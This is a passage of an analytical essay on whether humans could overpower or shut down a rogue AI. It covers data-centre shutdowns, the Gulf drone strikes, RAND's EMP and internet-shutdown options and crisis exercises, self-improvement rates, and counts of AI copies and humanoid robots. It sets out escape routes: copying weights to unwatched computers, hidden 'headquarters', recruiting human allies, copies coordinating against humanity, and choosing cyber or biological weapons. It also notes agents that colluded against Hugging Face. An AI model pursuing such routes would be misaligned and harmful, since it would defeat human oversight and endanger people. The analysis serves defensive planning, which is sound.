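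A large AI model that survived by spreading across ordinary home computers would run slowly. A good graphics card holds about 24 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need about 42 home computers working together. The model would have to pass data through all of them in turn to produce each fragment of a word. If each step over the internet took 30 milliseconds, one fragment would take about 1.3 seconds, whereas a data centre produces dozens per second. However, many such groups of computers could work at once, and smaller models, which have been getting more capable, fit on one home computer.

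### When cutting the power works

Most of today's strongest models are in the easiest position for defenders, because their developers keep the weights private and run them in data centres whose addresses they know. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, but the operators have a list of the sites. Staff can stop the software, switch off the servers and, if neither works, open the circuit breakers and keep the generators from starting. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues call shutting down AI systems contained in data centres "relatively technically straightforward".

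This substantially supports the argument from force. If a technician is standing at the breaker, an AI system in this position cannot use its skill at mathematics or programming to resist. It would need to have kept the technician from getting there or arranged for a copy of itself elsewhere.

The law is beginning to require some means of stopping AI systems. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a way to deactivate them safely. The three consider its practical effect debatable. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

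An AI system is easy to destroy only while its weights stay where they are. Once a developer publishes them or a thief takes them, nobody has a complete list of places to shut down. A rogue AI might also copy its own weights to computers that nobody is watching. Barnett and colleagues therefore count securing weights and limiting their publication among the most important preparations for a halt. Preventing a theft of the weights may do more to keep a shutdown possible than any use of force afterwards.

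### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Soon afterwards another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

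The buildings were easy to damage. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and that water from firefighting then caused more damage. AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that data centres are huge and hard to hide.

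The effect on services was much smaller. Chan found only local disruption, whereas earlier software faults at AWS interrupted services around the world. AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three zones. The zones are far enough apart that most accidents would affect only one, but within 100 kilometres of each other so that they can exchange data quickly. If one data centre fails, others in its zone take over its work. Chapple said that losing one would be relatively unimportant, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) reported that the damage in the Gulf was bad enough to impair services that banks and governments relied on.

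Repairs have gone badly. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

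A handful of drones put large computing sites out of use for more than six months. Most of the work done there moved to other sites, but any data without a copy elsewhere were lost. An AI model would have been lost too if its weights had been stored only in an affected zone.

The comparison with a rogue AI is imperfect. AWS urged its customers to move and had spare computers to offer them, whereas a rogue AI would have to find a host without the owner's help or have copied itself in advance. Iran said it had hit the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work; it was not trying to find and destroy one program in every region of the world. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

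### A nuclear pulse against a worldwide AI

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a global cutoff almost impossible, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the hardest case, a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that the US government has already judged to be an imminent and catastrophic danger. Following an earlier RAND study of extinction risk, he also assumes that the AI could survive without human maintainers. He looks for methods with worldwide reach that the United States could use alone and at short notice, and examines three.

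His first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of molecules in the upper air. The electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off a very short, strong burst of radio energy. Wires on the ground pick up the burst like antennas, and the resulting voltage may burn out whatever is attached to them. A slower part of the pulse can damage power grids.

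The fast part of the pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. Many small electronic parts could not survive that. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be particularly well shielded. Devices also differ in their wiring and protection against static electricity. He concludes that nobody could know the effect without setting off a real pulse.

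The best-known real electromagnetic pulse came from Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962 in which a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out some 300 streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Modern chips are more delicate than the electrical equipment of 1962, so the test is weak evidence either way about whether a pulse would destroy an AI system.

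A high explosion reaches a wide area weakly. To get the strongest field on the ground, the weapon generally has to explode below 100 kilometres. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area the size of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it strongly would take

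(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Covering the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 weapons. Vermeer offers the tenth as an extreme illustration, and the true number could be well above or below 150. Round areas have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would raise the 150 to about 180 even with perfect aim. If defenders knew where the important computers were, they could target those with far fewer weapons, though it would usually be simpler to cut the power.

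The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so the number alone does not rule the idea out, but it would also need suitable designs and enough missiles to carry them. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Vermeer's other doubts are more serious. A barrage of American nuclear weapons over other countries would look like the start of a nuclear war, and those countries might respond with their own nuclear weapons. The pulse would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover while people still lacked electricity, communications or the computers they needed to fight it. He judges it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

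### Shutting down the internet, and setting AI against AI

The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere or coordinate its instances. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. Governments could disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect the buildings and undersea cables that carry much of the traffic.

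Each of these methods has an obvious weakness. Many companies direct internet traffic, and many of them are outside the United States, so one government could hardly control them all at once. The directory exists mainly because people are bad at remembering numerical addresses, which an AI could use directly. The physical network has more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private lines. Disconnecting it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and they could slow traffic badly without stopping it.

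Even a complete shutdown of the internet would leave the AI running wherever it already was. People would still have to find and remove it, and to organise the search without being online.

The third option is to attack the rogue AI with other software instead of human force. One kind of program would spread through computers and use up their capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer calls these programs "digital vermin", a term he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. Another kind is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but he considers it highly speculative.

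The hunter AI would have a large advantage in computing power, since governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to find computers and break through their defences. But the hunter would also have to act quickly and independently against an adaptable opponent, and people would be less sure of controlling it the more independence they gave it. Tight restrictions might keep it under control but cause it to lose. People who relied on it would be trusting one AI to behave well and save them from another, which would not show that humans can always overpower machines.

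Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, with a nuclear pulse as the last resort. He concludes that none of them is reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is more important because there is no good remedy.

The paper supports a narrower conclusion than its scenarios may suggest. Vermeer's doubts concern what one country could do alone and in a hurry, after a rogue AI had spread. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to data centres, as well as any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes bombing power stations and computing sites, and attacking electronics with high-powered microwaves, because a first look suggested that neither could easily reach the whole world. Many of these measures would be the sensible response to an AI that had reached only a few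 places, and he expects them to be a critical part of any overall strategy. Several countries acting on an agreed plan would have better options, including many local shutdowns at once.

### What governments would need beforehand

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that such preparation might involve. Their main subject is an orderly international halt to dangerous AI work, but many of the measures would also help in an emergency. They rate the technical readiness of 15 measures as high, meaning no technical obstacle stands in the way, 12 as medium, and 8 as low, meaning not even a working prototype exists.

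The measures rated most ready concern large objects or goods that pass through few hands, which is where AI is easiest to stop. Governments could already track shipments of AI chips, inspect data centres, watch for new chip factories and verify that existing ones had closed. The technology for chips that report their own location, and for monitoring or restricting home computers, is much less ready. Publishing fewer model weights is technically simple, but making a model that runs only on approved hardware is still a research project.

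The ratings don't account for whether governments would agree to a measure. Espionage and tracking the movements of leading researchers, for example, both get high ratings. One of the plans the MIRI researchers assess relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They find that most of the plans also need some measures from the low group, and they warn that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait.

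They also suggest ways to find a rogue AI and slow its spread in an emergency. Investigators might trace it through its network address or by recognising text it had written. Cloud companies, banks and online job markets could check that their customers were human. Governments could ask the public not to help it. Stock exchanges and power grids could have automatic cut-outs to stop one failure from setting off others.

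If the AI had spread to personal computers, the MIRI researchers are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. For that case, they suggest research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and very widespread cyberattacks. A few months later, Vermeer examined options similar to two of these and was unenthusiastic about them.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

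All of these measures depend on somebody knowing what is happening and giving the order. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes a series of crisis exercises in which RAND tested this assumption. The team ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

Each exercise lasted two hours. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Fifty people took part in all, 11 to 14 per exercise. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

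In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had turned cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems against their users. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

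The first major difficulty was attribution, or working out who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war that might call for military moves to deter China from acting around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while running a joint emergency operation with it, so a wrong guess might have ruined the right response. All four groups wanted the two governments to agree, before any crisis, on a way for the United States to contact China about a rogue AI.

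The designers built this uncertainty into the story, so people's complaints about it are less informative than the fact that they preferred incompatible responses. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of vital services and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. Not knowing who was responsible is therefore less of an obstacle to local shutdowns than to anything involving missiles or alliances.

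The second difficulty was that participants did not know what they could switch off. They doubted that the government could carry out a large, coordinated shutdown, and they had no detailed list of the systems that most needed unplugging. Private companies own most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad. Some participants proposed physical off switches, since an intruder might already control the software, while others raised questions about security and civil rights. By the second half, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They still wanted to strike back, and suggested measures ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

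Four short exercises with invited experts cannot predict how a real government would behave. The scenario also began when the agents were already killing people, so participants could not act on earlier, smaller signs. Real warnings might come sooner, but people would have to notice them. In 2026, AI developers sometimes discovered misbehaviour by their own systems only weeks after it happened.

### The cost of switching off

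Even officials who knew what to switch off might hesitate, because other people depend on the same computers. The drone damage in the Gulf interrupted banking and government services in two small countries. A shutdown of the whole internet would, in Vermeer's account, also disrupt factories, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces, unless countries had prepared for it. Participants in the RAND exercises expected serious side effects from their emergency measures and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. In two of the exercises, they discussed whether the public should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some favoured this as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

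The decision can be put as a simple sum. Let *C* be the cost of a shutdown and *L* the loss that a successful one would prevent. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is genuine and *q* the chance that the shutdown works, then acting is worth the cost on average when

p > C / (q × L)

Suppose that the disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown, and that the shutdown would work half the time. Officials should then act if there is at least a 2 per cent chance that the alarm is genuine. If the disaster would do only ten times as much harm and the shutdown would work one time in four, they should wait until the chance reaches 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real officials would dispute all of them, but local shutdowns that do little harm are valuable because officials can order them on weaker evidence. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one means isolating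 a single data centre for an afternoon, but a government could not tolerate even one if its only effective measure were to black out a continent.

If officials wait for more evidence, they can be surer that the alarm is genuine, but an AI that is spreading becomes harder to stop. In the RAND scenario, proof that AI agents were responsible arrived after a week, when the agents were already running factories.

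## Self-improvement and the loss of a physical lead

Premise 2 of the argument from force is that people will stay able to overpower or destroy any machine. The main reason to doubt it is self-improvement. If each generation of AI produced a better one faster than the last one did, a physical lead that looked safe might disappear within a few years. But better software adds physical strength only after someone uses it to build better robots, factories or weapons, and some of these take far longer to build than others.

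### From software to physical power

The times in this table are rough figures for human engineers working with today's tools.

| Step | Time | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers produce a better AI model | Months | Training runs, and computing power for experiments |
| A robot maker retrains the control software and updates its robots | Days to months | Differences between simulation and reality |
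| Engineers bring a better actuator into production | One to three years | Prototypes, wear tests, new tooling |
| A company builds a factory | One to four years | Permits, machinery, skilled workers |
| An army gets a new weapon | Weeks for a modified small drone, over ten years for a fighter aircraft | Testing, production, training |

A software update is the quickest way to make existing robots more dangerous. Developers can train a control program much faster in simulation than in the real world. In 2018, OpenAI gave the program for a robot hand about a hundred years of simulated practice in 50 hours. The maker can then send the finished program over the internet to every robot of that model.

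A software update could remove much of people's advantage over humanoids in balance, handling and recovery from collisions, because that advantage comes largely from better control. An update can't add torque to a motor or energy to a battery, though many of the robots that failed at the Beijing games had strong enough motors and failed because of poor control. The main obstacle to improving control is that simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, so engineers have to test on real robots and repair the ones that fall.

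New hardware takes longer. Testing whether a gear lasts 5,000 hours takes about seven months of continuous running. Engineers can shorten such tests by overloading the part, but they can't safely skip them. Tesla delivered the first cars from its Shanghai plant about a year after breaking ground, which was unusually fast. The chipmaker TSMC needed more than three years for its first factory in Arizona. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready in 2015.

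### When improvement feeds on itself

AI progress would speed up by itself only if AI added to the research workforce faster than the remaining discoveries got harder. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software capability here means the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of computers, and cumulative research effort means all the research done so far.

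To double capability once, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, which halves the time the work takes. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.2 each takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates, and at r = 0.7 each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows.

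These small differences compound. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At r = 1.2, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over six years, and the tenth would take about four months. At r = 0.7, ten doublings would take 53 years, and the tenth would take more than 14 years.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review estimates of r. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. By the formula above, the first doubling would have to take two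 to six months. They think this is possible because one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the usual models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to humans would limit progress, and if only capability improved, the same computing power would be spread over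 more and more tasks. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 and the returns on efficiency, the nearest match to r, at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval for the latter from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling would take about 96 per cent as long as the last. At the bottom of the interval it would take more than twice as long, and at the top about two-thirds as long. Software alone set off an explosion in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which is close to even odds and so gives little reason to expect either outcome. Most of the uncertainty that could be resolved concerns how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

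Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers does only a limited amount of useful work. In that case, software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if progress were so easy that a fixed team of humans would cause one too. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell.

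### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence that AI is helping to improve itself comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chan and colleagues cite the company's figures for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

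METR's estimate is imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration shows up clearly only with Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

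The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

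METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecast, so the two are not independent evidence. The forecasters' record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. In November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, but the forecasts have changed so much in nine months that they could change again.

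Tests of research skill also give conflicting results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a single coding agent, shared by all the models, ran the experiments. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). That advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead measured the final quality of the results, they found no acceleration, and performance doubled only every 14.6 months.

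TasteVal supplies the problem, but a researcher also has to decide which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other humans and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers may sometimes be wrong, so agreement with them is only an indirect measure of good judgement.

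Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR's about its own work. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research and development. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was more optimistic. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the company's measurements, but it is more recent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does.

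AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading company. But a larger workforce would speed up research for a while even if every discovery made the next one much harder, so the speedup doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Finding out would take several more rounds of improvement.

### How soon could research produce decisive weapons?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known defenders of the view that a superhuman AI would quickly gain physical power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first project to build such an AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. An AI might prepare in secret and act only when its weapons were ready. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a superhuman AI would look for a way to avoid relying on slow human industry. His example was an AI that designed proteins, ordered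 them by post from commercial laboratories and got an unwitting person to combine them into tiny machines that could build better ones.

Both arguments depend on how far thinking can replace experiment. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman mind to learn far more from each observation than people do, and so to need few tests. His 2008 example assumed that the AI could predict how proteins fold, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020. Biologists gained a very useful tool, but no molecular factories followed, and drug companies still spend years on trials. This shows that an AI can solve a famously hard problem on the way to a technology and still leave most of the work to do. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a narrow program, not the superhuman mind he describes.

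The time a weapons project takes can be written as

T = D/s + B

where *D* is the time humans would need for the thinking, *s* is how many times faster AI does it, and *B* is the time for building and testing. If D is four years and B is six, an AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 6.4, and an infinitely fast one cuts it only to six. To do much better, the AI has to reduce B, by getting designs right with fewer tests or choosing weapons that existing factories can make.

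The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some support to both sides. About nine-tenths of its cost went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium, so cleverer physicists alone could not have saved most of the effort. But once a rich government gave the project priority, the United States overcame the physical obstacles and went from almost no nuclear industry to a working bomb in about three years, with human scientists and 1940s machinery.

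Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials take time. They also describe cases where these constraints are weak. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, where an attacker needs no new factory. This could tempt rivals to strike first. Attackers have a similar advantage in biology, since a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. An AI seeking a quick advantage would have good reason to choose such weapons, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky are more convincing about them than about new fleets of warships or robots.

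### How long the lead could last

The weakest part of the human lead is a person's physical advantage over a single robot. It depends heavily on robots' poor control of their bodies, and better software could remove it in months for any robot whose motors are already strong enough. The human lead in armed conflict should last longer, because it rests on factories, weapons and supplies that an AI would have to build or take over. If r is well above 1, however, software might go through many generations during even a three- or four-year delay in building weapons, and the side with the better AI would spend that time planning how to use those weapons or do without them.

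As AI systems improve, people can use them to design defences, find weaknesses in software and test vaccines, as long as people control the best ones. But their lead would then depend on AI, and the same research would strengthen an opponent if the AI stopped cooperating or someone stole its weights. Factories and experiments are slow, which makes premise 2 plausible for some years but gives no reason to think that human superiority will be permanent.

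## Multiplication: copies of software and robots that build robots

Machines no better than today's could also end people's physical lead by outnumbering them. Software can multiply within hours if computers are available to run it, but robots can multiply only as fast as mines, factories and power stations allow.

### How many copies could run at once

The supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. Holden Karnofsky estimated that limit in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do anything a person can do from a computer. He took its computing needs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing figures consistent with a fairly early arrival, around 2036.

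Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the computing work that went into training could run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
3. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each.

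The number of copies of an AI system that can run at once depends on how long its training took. Computers that trained the system in a year could run 300 million copies. If the same training took only four months, the computers must be three times as powerful and could run over 900 million.

Karnofsky points out that several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could look for ways to run more copies on each one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* links running more copies per computer to self-improvement, since better algorithms let the same chips support more AI researchers.

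The inputs look very different in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025, which is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. Running a model is cheaper too. A model needs about two operations for each weight it uses, so one that uses 100 billion weights to produce a fragment of a word needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per fragment, or 10¹³ per second at 50 fragments a second. The same division now gives

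5 × 10²⁶ / 10¹³ = 5 × 10¹³ seconds

or about 1.6 million years. By this reckoning, the computers that trained a leading model of 2025 could run between one and two million copies for a year, not 300 million. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than during training, which lowers the figure, but large developers own more computers than they use to train any one model, which raises it. Chan and colleagues' estimate that one developer's computers could match millions of top researchers is in the same range.

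Karnofsky's training figure looks too high, since systems trained with far less computing already do part of their developers' research. His population figure was too high for the present but may not be for long. Barnett's team cites tenfold growth in the world's computing capacity every two years. If one developer's capacity grew at that rate, 1.6 million copies would become 300 million in about four and a half years, even without better algorithms.

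Electricity would be a serious obstacle to running hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system. If one server drawing 12 kilowatts runs a hundred copies at once, a million copies need 10,000 servers and 120 megawatts, which one large data centre can supply. Three hundred million would need 36 gigawatts, roughly Britain's average electricity demand.

### Copies without bodies

Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could still recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money to pay for both. He is answering the argument that humans can keep control by force, which usually relies on software having no body. He compares the AI systems to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. Most governments would take such people seriously, even though they could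 not physically fight anyone on Earth.

Karnofsky accepts that AI systems would have a harder time if people could unplug them. If their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The systems would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the systems might hide their real work on a company's own machines. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky doesn't think keeping the number of AI systems low would remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could rent or break into computers that people were using for something else.

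This is a good answer to the claim that software cannot use force. It is less convincing as an account of how hundreds of millions of copies would win, because it assumes from the start that AI systems coordinate with one another against humanity. A campaign on that scale needs a shared plan and constantly updated information about the world, much like what a large military staff provides, and adding copies doesn't produce either. Copies of one model may agree more easily than people do, since they share weights and perhaps goals. OpenAI's agents did work together against Hugging Face. But planning a war would take many more messages, payments and rented servers, and each would leave evidence for investigators. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, though he notes that people in civil wars often start fighting very suddenly when they see a chance of success.

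The sites that could run a vast number of copies are also the easiest to switch off. On the assumptions above, a hidden site drawing one megawatt, as much as about 800 American homes, could run about 8,000 instances. That many tireless experts could do a great deal of harm, but they would only be as numerous as the staff of a large company. To rival humanity in numbers, the AI systems would need either many such sites or the continued use of data centres whose owners had not noticed anything wrong.

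### How many humanoids there are

Firms that count humanoid robots disagree on the totals. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the market researcher Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipped, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) reports about 16,000 newly installed. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. Some of the disagreement probably comes from robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels, which not everyone would call humanoid.

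Counterpoint, whose series is the most recent, counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Adding the 16,000 installed in 2025 gives a stock of about 54,000 at the end of September. This estimate excludes the few robots built before 2025 and doesn't subtract those that have broken.

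Counterpoint Research (2026) found that only 13 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, or about 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing. More than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. Human workers using ordinary factory machinery are responsible for nearly all the recent growth in humanoid numbers. Many of the best-selling models are also small, so the total number of humanoids overstates how many could overpower an adult.

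The companies' targets are much larger than their deliveries. UBTECH, a Chinese maker that supplies car factories, delivered about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised its full-year goal for one series to 5,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 in the same six months. AgiBot says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that it had built 20,000 in total by September, which fits Counterpoint's counts reasonably well.

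The gap is widest at Tesla. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report that the company was building several hundred robots a week in August, mostly for its own testing and data collection. Managers wanted to reach 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), the first production line, in California, has a planned capacity of a million robots a year, and a second in Texas is meant to reach ten million. Tesla's third-quarter results gave no output figure. Musk said that 20,000 a week was at least another year away and that other companies would get their first robots around the end of 2027. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and the supply of the scarcest part limits how many robots Tesla can build. The hands are the hardest part to make, and Lambert reports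 that they break.

### How long billions of robots would take

Even a factory that made ten million robots a year would need 800 years to make one for every person on Earth. Robots could reach such numbers in a human lifetime only if factories multiplied as well, so that output kept growing with the stock. If the stock has a constant doubling time *T*, then after a time *t* it is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

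where N₀ is the stock at the start. Reaching a number *N* takes log₂(N/N₀) doublings. From 100,000 robots to 8 billion is a factor of 80,000, or 16.3 doublings, which takes about 16 years if the doubling time is a year and 8 years if it is six months. Starting from the 54,000 humanoids that exist now takes 17.2 doublings.

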